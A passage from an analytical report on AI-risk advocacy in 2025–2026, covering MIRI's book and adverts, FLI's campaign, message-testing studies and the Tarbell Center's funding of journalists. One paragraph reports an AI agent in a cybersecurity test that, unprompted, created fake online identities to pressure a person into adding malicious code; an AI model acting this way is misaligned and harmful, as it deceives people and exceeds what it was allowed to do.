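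The book also reached at least one of the people MIRI most wanted to reach, Representative Greg Casar. According to TheZvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reading it convinced him of the danger before the break-ins and resignations of 2026 brought many of his colleagues to the subject. Soares had struggled to get lawmakers' attention before those events. Afterward, he told the magazine site Intelligencer, he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do.

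Those opportunities came from news events that no strategist had arranged. But lawmakers who suddenly wanted an explanation knew whom to ask, partly because Soares had written a well-known book. MIRI had expected rock and wave to work together in roughly this way. Still, one congressman's conversion is thin evidence, and TheZvi, who tells the story under the words "Eliezer Yudkowsky's methods work", sides with MIRI.

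MIRI set out to raise $6 million for its next year, including $1.6 million in matching funds, to hire more people and try new ways of alerting the public. Some readers of the appeal questioned what it had achieved so far. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said its past was a poor guide because the new projects would differ from anything it had tried before, though donors could take the book as some evidence that it could do unfamiliar things well. That argument is reasonable up to a point, but it relies on MIRI's best year to judge a long record.

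MIRI also took up a kind of activism that it had left to others in 2024. By August 2026, it was asking visitors to its website to pledge to join a march in Washington, which would go ahead only if 100,000 people promised to attend. The condition reassures people who don't want to march in a small crowd and protects the organisers from photographs of a low turnout.

### Teachers, coaches and first dates

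The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took the opposite approach in its American advertising. In February 2026 it launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million campaign that cost more than MIRI was trying to raise for its whole year. Combs described 60-second films from the campaign in *'Protect what's human'*, an article for the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National*. In one, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates that shaped their parents. The narrator adds that machines can't raise children and that people should have a say in the future of AI. Another film honours the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

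FLI also chose Megan Garcia as a spokesperson, whose background is very different from that of a computer science professor. Her son took his own life after long conversations with an AI chatbot. She testified before Congress and sued Google and the chatbot's maker, Character.ai, later settling out of court. She can describe what happened to her family without asking people to believe a forecast, and nobody could accuse her of advertising the product. FLI insisted that the campaign was "pro-human" and not against technology, which makes it easier for people who use AI at work to agree with it.

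Combs quotes nothing about extinction from either film. Only four months earlier, FLI had released its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so it hadn't lost interest in the larger danger. It was using different messages for people who might sign a public statement and people watching television at home. A month later it joined unions, churches, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the Institute for Family Studies in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

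MIRI's worry about compromise applies to these films. Lawmakers could meet the demand to "regulate AI" by setting age limits for chatbots, and many viewers would reasonably feel that they had won. The companies could then keep developing superintelligence. FLI might answer that a country that has regulated AI once will find it easier to do so again, and the Steinhausers argue much the same. Shapira told them he doubted that small laws and protests against data centres would lead to action quickly enough, but the Steinhausers saw both as necessary steps in building a coalition that could regulate superintelligence later. Neither side can cite a country where AI law has developed in the way it prefers.

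### Video creators

In 2026, safety groups also began recruiting people with large audiences on YouTube and similar sites, like the video makers who met in Berkeley. The largest such effort is Team Human's *#TeamHuman*. According to its site, the participating creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. They include Mark Rober, who makes videos about engineering, and Kurzgesagt, a channel of animated science films. CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. Signers are also asked for a postcode so that each signature can go to their own representative as well.

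The statement that visitors sign says AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". That is firmer than anything the heads of the AI companies signed in 2023. The site says that AI could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity, or the last. It then lists scams, deepfakes, artists competing with copies of themselves, and children growing up with algorithms that no parent chose. CAIS kept its 2023 statement to one sentence to avoid diluting the message with a longer list, but here it supports a campaign that lists many harms.

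The 300 million figure probably includes many people several times, since people who follow one science channel are likely to follow others, and many subscribers will skip a video about AI. But unlike an advertiser, Rober has an audience that chose to follow him and has watched him for years, so his warning may carry some of the trust that ERO hoped to gain from newspapers. A twenty-minute video can also develop an argument more fully than most op-eds, though it has to hold viewers' attention.

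### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest argument for leading with nearer harms. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to press governments to prevent it, but they don't think talking about extinction will get people to act. They give three psychological reasons for this.

People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, a psychological theory of how people cope with knowing they will die, such reminders make them defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. People are also bad at imagining exponential growth, so a forecast that AI will soon improve itself rapidly feels unrealistic. And they remember and care more about things they can connect with their own lives, such as losing a job or worrying about a child, than about an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

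Trippenbach and colleagues cite search data as evidence that this has held campaigners back. Few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot. The timing suggests that his story led people to look up regulation when the letter and the statement had not. But search terms are an imperfect measure of worry, because somebody frightened by the CAIS statement might look up Geoffrey Hinton, or nothing at all.

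The researchers also ran a direct test in October 2025 to learn which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

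Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. The messages about children had the most consistent scores, and even people without children ranked the theme second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants, so people did not reject every message about mass death.

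### What the message test leaves open

A forced choice ranks the messages but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is on its own. All of them might persuade many people, or hardly any. Although the paper is about mobilisation, the researchers only asked participants which message they found compelling and didn't check whether they signed or wrote anything afterwards. Their own focus groups suggest that this matters, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely linked the threat to politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A campaign about jobs could therefore hold people's attention but lead them to retrain instead of taking political action.

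Three short messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. One poor message about mental health, in which a person says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for its whole theme. Short messages probably also favour familiar subjects. "AI could take your job" needs no explanation, whereas most people need several steps of argument to see why software would kill them. The test is therefore more useful to advocates for designing a poster than for writing a book.

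Extinction does better in surveys than in the message test. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of some 10,000 people in five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships. Similar numbers of people seem to worry about each of the three, and if there is a difference, it is in which worry they are prepared to act on.

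Trippenbach and colleagues address the counterexample of nuclear weapons, whose opponents frightened the public for decades with an extinction message. The researchers even name *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success. They reply that nuclear war was closer to people's experience, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in Europe and Asia. This works less well for the film's American audience, most of whom had never been near a bombed city. The researchers also list the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* as a success, and in 2006 few of its viewers could have traced anything in their own lives to climate change. Both films gave people something to look at, so perhaps pictures can substitute for experience.

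### The case for naming extinction

Advocates who prefer plain speech say that people who join over one grievance won't necessarily stay for another. An organiser at PauseAI has reported that recruiting through artists' grievances against AI companies failed. The Dutch petition also supports this view, since it failed to win over two digital-rights organisations even though PauseAI's founder had softened it. These are two anecdotes from one movement, and PauseAI is hard to recruit for. An illustrator who wants payment for copied drawings might join a campaign for that but have no interest in a worldwide pause.

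Choosing a message because it tests well also raises a question of honesty. MIRI's communications manager thought audiences could detect when a campaigner who fears extinction talks about jobs for that reason. Campaigners who worry about both, as PauseAI and FLI can plausibly claim to, are not being dishonest when they start with the concern that listeners understand. But a charity founded to prevent human extinction still needs a good answer when a journalist asks why it is making films about first dates, because saying that the topic tests well sounds like an admission of insincerity.

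The two messages also attract different opponents. Economists object to the claim that AI will destroy jobs, as do employers who say it creates them, while critics of the claim that AI will destroy humanity say the real problem is something else.

### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Di Nuovo and Vinanzi (2026), robotics and AI researchers at Sheffield Hallam University in England, made that objection in *The AI Doomsday Lie*, amid September's burst of coverage. They began with a test from the month before, in which an AI agent working on a cybersecurity challenge had, without being told to, invented online identities to pressure a human into adding malicious code to software. The attempt failed, apparently without harm to anyone outside the test. Di Nuovo and Vinanzi called the behaviour novel and notable, but warned against concluding directly from it that a machine would decide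 to wipe out humanity. In their view, the real AI crisis is already under way in hospitals and classrooms.

The critics could be right about hospitals and still be wrong about distraction, because that objection also requires that people who worry about extinction worry less about other harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the best evidence on this, and in them stories about extinction did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Critics who say that extinction talk makes ordinary people forget about bias or misinformation are therefore probably mistaken, at least about what happens soon after people read it.

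The same finding also weakens an argument against films about children and work, which some advocates of plain speech fear will leave the public indifferent to extinction. If worries don't compete in people's minds, a viewer moved by FLI's films may be just as open to MIRI's book. But politicians' time is limited, and a committee that spends its spring on chatbots for teenagers has less time for a treaty.

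### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tested something close to the idea that thoughts of death make most people reject the message. If they do, an audience that spent an hour hearing about extinction should have left less convinced, or at least unmoved. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, including that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

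About 180 people came. They answered anonymous questions on their phones before and after, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely without outside interference. The median answer rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose by about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

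| How much they already knew | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reach the general public, but the top row reflects only nine people out of fifteen. The experts' decline reflects two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but acknowledge that the group is too small to show a trend.

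The audience was also unrepresentative of the public, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study had no comparison group. Some people may have given higher answers afterwards because they knew what the speaker hoped to see, although anonymity should have reduced this. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems.

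The survey does show that a blunt message does not necessarily drive away a willing audience. Only six people lowered their estimates, and the share who strongly agreed with the CAIS statement rose from 73 to 85 percent. The survey is much less useful for choosing between messages, because nobody in the hall heard a talk about jobs instead. People who avoid thinking about death, the group that worries Trippenbach and colleagues, presumably did not attend. Most campaigns also have about a minute with their audience, rather than an hour with a patient questioner.

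### An advert that leaves out the argument

In November 2026 MIRI made a one-minute advertising film with the agency Don't Panic. It planned to show the film in cinemas and to run outdoor advertising in New York. The campaign presents AI companies as having signed everybody up to terms that nobody has read. MIRI's chief executive said the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and should be able to see them and say no.

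The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, sets out the supposed terms as if the companies had written them. Visitors read that they have accepted AI that is already escaping control, that its makers don't understand, and that "will very likely kill everyone". The words "You don't have to accept this" appear under each term, and visitors can add their names at the end. The picture that represents the site is a close-up of a girl's eye with an X reflected in it. MIRI hasn't softened its claim since 2024, but it now presents extinction as a personal matter, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought had been missing.

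The film drew criticism from people who share MIRI's fears. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would persuade anybody new. rcc argued that the film never defines superintelligence, and that some viewers might confuse the word with "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's new name for AI in general. The film also presents superintelligence as a threat to everything we love without explaining why. In rcc's view, a good emotional appeal makes people feel bad about something and then shows them how to stop it. The film makes people feel bad about extinction, but its request is about superintelligence, and it doesn't connect the two. It therefore convinces them only that human extinction would be bad, which they already thought.

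Caleb Biddulph replied that films such as *The Terminator* had already made the connection, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later. Seth Herd thought that almost any advertising was better than none, because a cause that never advertises looks like one few people care about. He added that most informed people had heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, so the idea of AI disobeying its makers was no longer strange. rcc agreed that emotion could come first but doubted that viewers could supply the missing step themselves. rcc thought most people's picture of AI came from bad customer-service chatbots, which are hard to imagine as killers.

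*Communications in Hard Mode*, by a writer who had just joined MIRI, had already described a continuing debate among its staff over how much emotion to put into their work. The writer thought that science should be dispassionate and that readers tend to distrust anyone who seems emotional about a scientific question, but that getting the whole world to respond would probably take some emotion too. In 2024 MIRI had wanted writers who restricted themselves to valid arguments, and a film that leaves the argument out is a large departure from that approach.

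The website presents more of the case than the film does. It links to reports on the Hugging Face break-in, a list of broken safety promises, and material on nuclear treaties that suggests governments could agree to stop. Cinema audiences see only the film and have to remember the website's address until the main feature ends.

Yet the website's most important claim, that AI will very likely kill everyone, has a similar gap. The first evidence it offers is the CAIS statement, and it names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories. They agreed that the risk of extinction deserves priority but did not say that extinction was likely, and a reader who checks the statement will notice the difference.

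## Building networks of journalists and paying for reporting

Campaigners have less control over news reports than over their own adverts and op-eds, because reporters and editors decide what goes into a report. Some advocates and donors brief reporters informally, train them or pay for their work, to influence who covers AI and how much those reporters know about it.

### Briefings, training and salaries

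Informal contact costs the least. For example, a researcher might explain a new paper over the phone, or a group might invite journalists for drinks, as ERO did in the Netherlands. Reporters gain an expert they can call before a deadline, and campaigners can make their case to someone whose article may reach thousands of people. The reporter can still quote a critic or decide not to write about the subject.

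Training takes longer and can affect everything a reporter writes afterwards. A reporter who knows how companies test their models for dangerous behaviour can read a safety report without relying on the company's press office. The funder gets better-informed reporters who probably also think the subject matters, since few people study something for months and decide it's unimportant. AI companies also train journalists. OpenAI (2026) lists sessions it held that year at conferences of Black, Hispanic, Asian American and LGBTQ+ journalists, where it showed reporters how to use AI in their daily work.

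Funders can pay a journalist's salary or expenses, which gives the journalist time to report on a chosen subject and gives the outlet work it might not have been able to afford. The funder gets more coverage of the subject but normally gives up any say over individual stories. A campaigner who pays for reporting on these terms may end up funding an article that criticises the campaign.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit in San Francisco, trains and pays journalists. Donors worried about AI risk have funded newsrooms mainly through the center, and critics of those donors use it as their main example.

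### A year as a Tarbell fellow

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities. Tarbell grew out of Training for Good, an effective altruist training organisation that Crosson had co-founded.

The Tarbell Center's main programme pays for journalists, most of them early in their careers, to work in established newsrooms. According to the center's *Fellowship*, fellows begin in June with a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, which includes guest lectures and graded assignments. They meet for a week in August, then work as reporters from September to May. Salaries range from $75,000 to $120,000, with up to $135,000 for senior fellows who have at least seven years' experience. In 2024 the center paid no more than $50,000.

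The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and Tarbell announced another 21 in September 2026. Fellows have worked at *TIME*, Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, *The Verge*, the *Los Angeles Times*, NBC News, CBS News, the *South China Morning Post* and *MIT Technology Review*, among others. Host editors direct their work, and *The Verge* has treated its fellows much like junior employees.

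In September 2025 the Tarbell Center told donors that 42 percent of former full-time fellows had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had left journalism, or had stayed with their host for another year at Tarbell's expense. A job the outlet pays for is better evidence of a fellow's value than a placement funded by Tarbell. The newsletter Understanding AI, for example, took over Kai Williams's salary from Tarbell, and its editor told subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that their money now paid for his work.

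### Grants for stories and newsrooms

Working journalists can apply to the Tarbell Center for a reporting grant of $1,000 to $20,000, which may cover any cost of a story, including their time. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) listed the subjects for the summer 2026 round as the conduct of leading AI companies, policy and politics, explainers and analysis, AI in governments and armed forces, the effects on work, and developments in China. Catastrophic risk was not a separate category, though a reporter could have proposed a story about it under several of these.

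Earlier grants paid for an investigation into the weapons company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, a series in *MIT Technology Review* about AI's energy use, and an article in *Le Monde* on how to test whether AI models are safe. Tarbell has also supported senior writers for longer periods. Nathaniel Popper, formerly of *The New York Times*, spent six months researching AI on a Tarbell residency before Bloomberg hired him as an editor.

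A fellow may cost about as much per article as an op-ed campaign. If a fellow paid $75,000 for a nine-month placement published one story a week, each story would cost about $1,900 in salary, compared with ERO's 2024 estimate of roughly $2,900 per article. But every ERO op-ed warns of extinction, while a fellow's story may be about chatbots in schools. A donor who wants only to spread that warning would probably do better to fund op-eds.

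In October 2026 Tarbell moved from supporting individual reporters to supporting whole newsrooms. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell planned to spend $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants were $250,000 to an NPR team covering power and influence and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show about AI that NPR distributes. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, listed priorities similar to those for the smaller grants, plus reporting on AI incidents and on AI's "transformative potential".

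*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, and that a few projects could get millions. A newsroom can easily refuse a $5,000 grant, but it may have to lay off staff if it loses a grant that pays for a whole team. Larger grants therefore give an outlet more reason to keep the funder happy, even if the funder never asks for anything.

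### What Tarbell wants from coverage

The Tarbell Center says its purpose is independent journalism about AI, not campaigning. It says it supports "fact-based reporting and diverse perspectives" so that people can debate AI's development openly. It does not tell fellows to support a pause or a treaty.

In its appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center says that advanced AI could arrive in five to 20 years and might bring AI-assisted bioterrorism, mass unemployment or loss of control. It predicts that newsrooms will fail to cover AI with enough urgency, partly because journalists are sceptical about such risks, and says they are sceptical because they haven't studied the evidence. It wants every major newsroom to have a team that understands large-scale risks, and wants reporters to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change. It also hopes reporters will recognise "warning shots", early incidents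 that point to worse ones, and tell decision-makers about them.

This outlook means that Tarbell has a view about what well-informed reporters will conclude. Its donors have reason to expect more coverage of AI's dangers, though the fellows are free not to provide it. The outlook does not make the fellows propagandists, since many climate reporters think climate change is urgent and still report on it fairly.

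Tarbell comes closest to advocacy in its own publication, Transformer, edited by Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* sets out some core views, encourages staff to share their own, and promises a range of opinions. In November 2026 Hashim published an article calling for the resignation of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Such calls are common in opinion writing, but Tarbell also pays reporters at other outlets to cover Nvidia, which makes it easier for critics to suspect those reporters of sharing Tarbell's views.

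### Who pays Tarbell

Most of the money comes from one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, shows that Tarbell received nearly $26 million between 2022 and September 2026.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
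| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | Less than 1% |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The database classifies Tarbell under both "AI governance, policy, and advocacy" and building the AI safety field, which suggests that people who track these grants see it as more than a journalism charity.

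The totals may be incomplete. Tarbell names Longview Philanthropy among the donors who have given at least $1 million, according to Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a hostile newsletter article, but Longview does not appear among the largest funders in the database.

Two of these donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, have also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that fellows cover. Tallinn led an early investment round. Amuse on X reports that Moskovitz and Tuna later moved a stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit. It also says that Tarbell refuses donations from the leading AI companies but accepts them from people who own shares in those companies. An article that damages OpenAI could therefore benefit Anthropic, a competitor in which Tarbell's donors have invested. Editors have reason to disclose this connection, though it does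 not show that anyone acted on it.

### The NBC story

On 15 October 2025, NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, an article by its Tarbell fellow. It reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The nonprofits said the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation. FLI was among the groups in the story.

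OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk at the time and suspected that he was backing some of its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied trying to intimidate anyone and said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence for that case. Encode, a group that had helped draft a California AI safety law, replied that Musk did not fund it and had never spoken to it.

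OpenAI also complained privately to NBC News, as Tani (2025) revealed that December in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. OpenAI's representatives objected to the reporting's funding, not its content, because Tarbell paid the author and FLI, one of the groups in the story, helped fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani on its complaint, and Crosson accused the company of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings.

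FLI provided only about 2 percent of Tarbell's total funding in the database, excluding the grants Tarbell received in 2026. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates FLI's donation to 2024. It is hard to believe that a reporter, even one who knew about the donation, would distort a story to please such a minor donor to their employer.

NBC should still have disclosed the connection from the start, because readers could not weigh a connection they did not know about. Semafor later faced a similar problem when it paid a firm run by the Trump adviser Jason Miller $100,000 to help find speakers for a conference while its reporters covered a company that was paying another of Miller's firms. TheWrap's *The Real Cost of Semafor's $100,000 Speaker Booker Conflict* found no evidence that Miller had influenced the coverage. But the media reporter Paul Farhi told TheWrap that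 the arrangement gave "the appearance of a conflict" and that Semafor should have told its journalists about it.

The complaint did not undermine the story's facts. OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, and Kwon disputed only their purpose. A reporter with no connection to Tarbell could have written the same article from the same documents and interviews.

### Free labour with a point of view

People who want AI to develop quickly with few restrictions, often called accelerationists, complained more broadly to Tani that newsrooms were in effect accepting free labour and favouring one ideology. NBC's timing helped their case, because it took on its fellow, funded by an outside donor, in September 2025 and then announced large layoffs in October that cut reporters on other subjects.

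The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* came out around the time Tani began asking questions and is based on a review of articles by the 2025 fellows. AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. The fellows also wrote about deepfakes, cheating, leaks of sensitive data, the energy use of data centres, chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, and models that mislead their users.

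Few of these subjects have much to do with extinction, and most are the more immediate harms that Roel Dobbe and other critics accuse extinction campaigners of ignoring. The *Examiner* conceded that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives any newsroom a reason to publish bad news about AI, whether or not it has a fellow.

Amuse on X made a more specific charge during the November 2026 controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Huang. The day after Hashim called for Huang's resignation, four Tarbell fellows published articles about the affair in *The Verge*, *USA Today*, *The Dispatch* and the *South China Morning Post*. Amuse on X called the articles "one message" and took them as proof of a campaign.

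Amuse on X's own description of the four articles does not support that. One criticised Huang, two considered consequences for national security and the chip trade, and one explained who one of the people involved was. Tarbell had 24 fellows at work and the story was dominating the news, so four articles in one day is not surprising. Amuse on X also acknowledged that *The New York Times* had broken the story in October and that none of the article's six authors was a Tarbell fellow.

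It had a better point about sources. The articles in *USA Today* and *The Dispatch* both quoted an expert from the Foundation for American Innovation, which, like Tarbell, receives money from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Readers would not learn of this connection from a note saying that Tarbell pays the reporter. When a few donors fund many of the organisations in a small field, reporters can consult several seemingly independent experts who all have the same backers.

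Coefficient Giving has also paid publications directly. In June 2025 it gave $1 million to *The Argument*, a centre-left magazine, for journalism about progress and economic growth. The *Examiner* noted that the magazine later praised a book warning that AI companies might destroy humanity. But the grant was for other subjects, and many publications without such a grant reviewed books on AI.

### What a firewall can do

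Tarbell's defence is that firewalls keep funders out of decisions about coverage. Crosson describes two, one between donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. He told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Tarbell also publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Verge*'s parent company also told Tani that the outlets' own editors supervised the fellows, though none would say so on the record. Semafor itself had hosted a fellow for several weeks in 2025 and ended the arrangement without publishing anything the fellow wrote. Tani thought fellows had produced real scoops, and that some of their work was favourable to AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think carefully before accepting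 reporters from an organisation with a viewpoint, because public trust in the media was already at a record low.

Major donors to Tarbell had invested in Anthropic, so the stories critical of that company make it less likely that fellows protect the donors' interests. They are weaker evidence about whether fellows exaggerate AI's dangers, since a safety advocate may also criticise Anthropic for building dangerous AI.

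Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety research group, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell after several of its fellows interviewed him. He found that they had read his papers, asked critical questions and made fewer mistakes than more experienced reporters. This is an encouraging sign about their training, but Hobbhahn shares much of Tarbell's outlook. An economist who thinks AI's dangers are exaggerated would be a better judge of the fellows' fairness.

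Tarbell's rules are typical of nonprofit news. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, follows standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News that let a newsroom accept money to cover a particular subject as long as it keeps control of the coverage. Foundations can pay for reporting on health or education under the same rule. The Examination, another nonprofit newsroom, has stricter rules. It names every donor of $5,000 or more and refuses donors whom its board considers to have a conflict of interest.

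But these rules mainly protect individual stories, and the critics object to the choice of subjects and people, which Tarbell still partly controls. Tarbell sets the priorities for its grants. It also gives fellowship applicants a work test and an interview before newsrooms meet them, so editors choose only among people Tarbell has already approved. According to the *Examiner*, Tarbell states on its website that it judges candidates on their journalism and their understanding of AI, not on ideology. But a selector who thinks that people who understand AI will worry about it could favour worried candidates without meaning to.

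A firewall also did not prevent NBC from omitting the disclosure. To catch the omission, an editor there would have had to compare Tarbell's donor list with the organisations in the story, which takes a few minutes but is easy to forget. Hosts could make this check routine for every fellow's article.

*Machine Gods* shows that disclosure gets harder as more money comes in. NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, examined the show's independence in NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026). The hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, own the show, and NPR's editors review it only when an excerpt will air on a news programme. McBride listed several sponsors whose advertisements the hosts read, including 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that came out of effective altruism. She also noted that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. Her column does not mention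 Tarbell's $480,000. Roose had already told Semafor that Tarbell did not interfere when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

### How to test for bias

To test for bias, researchers could compare fellows' articles with those of colleagues who covered AI for the same outlet in the same months. This would be fairer than counting the subjects that fellows choose, which cannot show bias because nobody knows what another reporter in the same job would have written. Researchers could remove the names and ask readers with different views of AI to rate each article's tone, accuracy and range of people quoted. They could also check how many of those people worked for organisations that share donors with Tarbell.

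That comparison could miss a change in the outlet as a whole. An editor might give the fellow all the safety stories, which would make the fellow look biased, or the fellow might persuade colleagues to write more of them, which would hide the difference between them. Researchers could instead compare how coverage changed at the outlet after the fellow arrived with how it changed at similar outlets that had no fellow. To see whether Tarbell selects people who are already worried about AI, they could compare the later work of fellows with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

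The *Examiner* looked only at fellows' articles, and Amuse on X focused on one news event. Tarbell's figures are similarly limited. They count journalists, projects and jobs, so they cannot show whether coverage became more accurate or readers became more aware of extinction risk.

They also cannot show how much of the coverage would have appeared anyway. TheZvi supports Tarbell's aims, but in a review that Manifund reproduces, he doubted whether people trying to report on AI still needed fellowships, because he already had more technology news than he could use. He wrote this in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026 gave editors more reasons to hire AI reporters. Tarbell's money seems better spent on long investigations and reporting from China, which few outlets can afford, than on another reporter covering daily news about OpenAI.

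### The AI industry's own money

OpenAI, which objected to Tarbell's support for NBC's reporter, also gives millions of dollars to journalism. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, which supports local nonprofit newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its software. CJR reported that some of the cash would go to about ten local outlets for experiments with AI. By the end of that deal, the project had made grants to 31 newsrooms. Axios reported in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* that OpenAI would add $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years.

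In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft also began funding a programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) said it would start with five news organisations in large American cities. Like Tarbell, Lenfest places fellows in newsrooms with outside funding, but its fellows are engineers who build things with AI. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024) reported, for example, that *The Seattle Times* planned to use AI to help sell advertisements and the *Minnesota Star Tribune* to experiment with article summaries.

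| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell, 2026 | NPR's Power and Influence team | $250,000 | Reporting on AI, money and politics |
| Tarbell, 2026 | *Machine Gods* | $480,000 | A show about AI |
| OpenAI, 2023 | American Journalism Project | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | Using AI in local newsrooms |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2024 | Lenfest Institute | $10 million | AI engineers and tools for city newspapers |
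| OpenAI, 2026 | American Journalism Project | $5 million, plus $3 million in credits | More newsrooms and shared AI tools |

The three industry deals total about $28 million, including software credits and Microsoft's share. Tarbell's donors have given it nearly as much, so the safety movement is not far behind the industry in funding journalism. This comparison excludes OpenAI's agreements to license news articles, which are commercial deals but still make publishers depend on its money.

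Most of OpenAI's grants pay newsrooms to use AI, whereas Tarbell's pay them to report on it, so Tarbell's are more likely to affect what readers learn about AI. OpenAI's grants could have a slower effect if publishers come to rely on the company's tools or hesitate to offend a funder that pays for some of their staff. OpenAI also hopes to improve opinions of its technology. Its head of intellectual property and content, Tom Rubin, told Axios that the partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society".

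Publishers that take OpenAI's money do not always cover AI favourably. *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, which takes part in the Lenfest programme, reported on the Berkeley meeting where video creators learned to warn their followers about rogue AI. One article cannot show that the grants have no influence. The same comparison with similar outlets would also be a fair test of whether OpenAI's money influences coverage.

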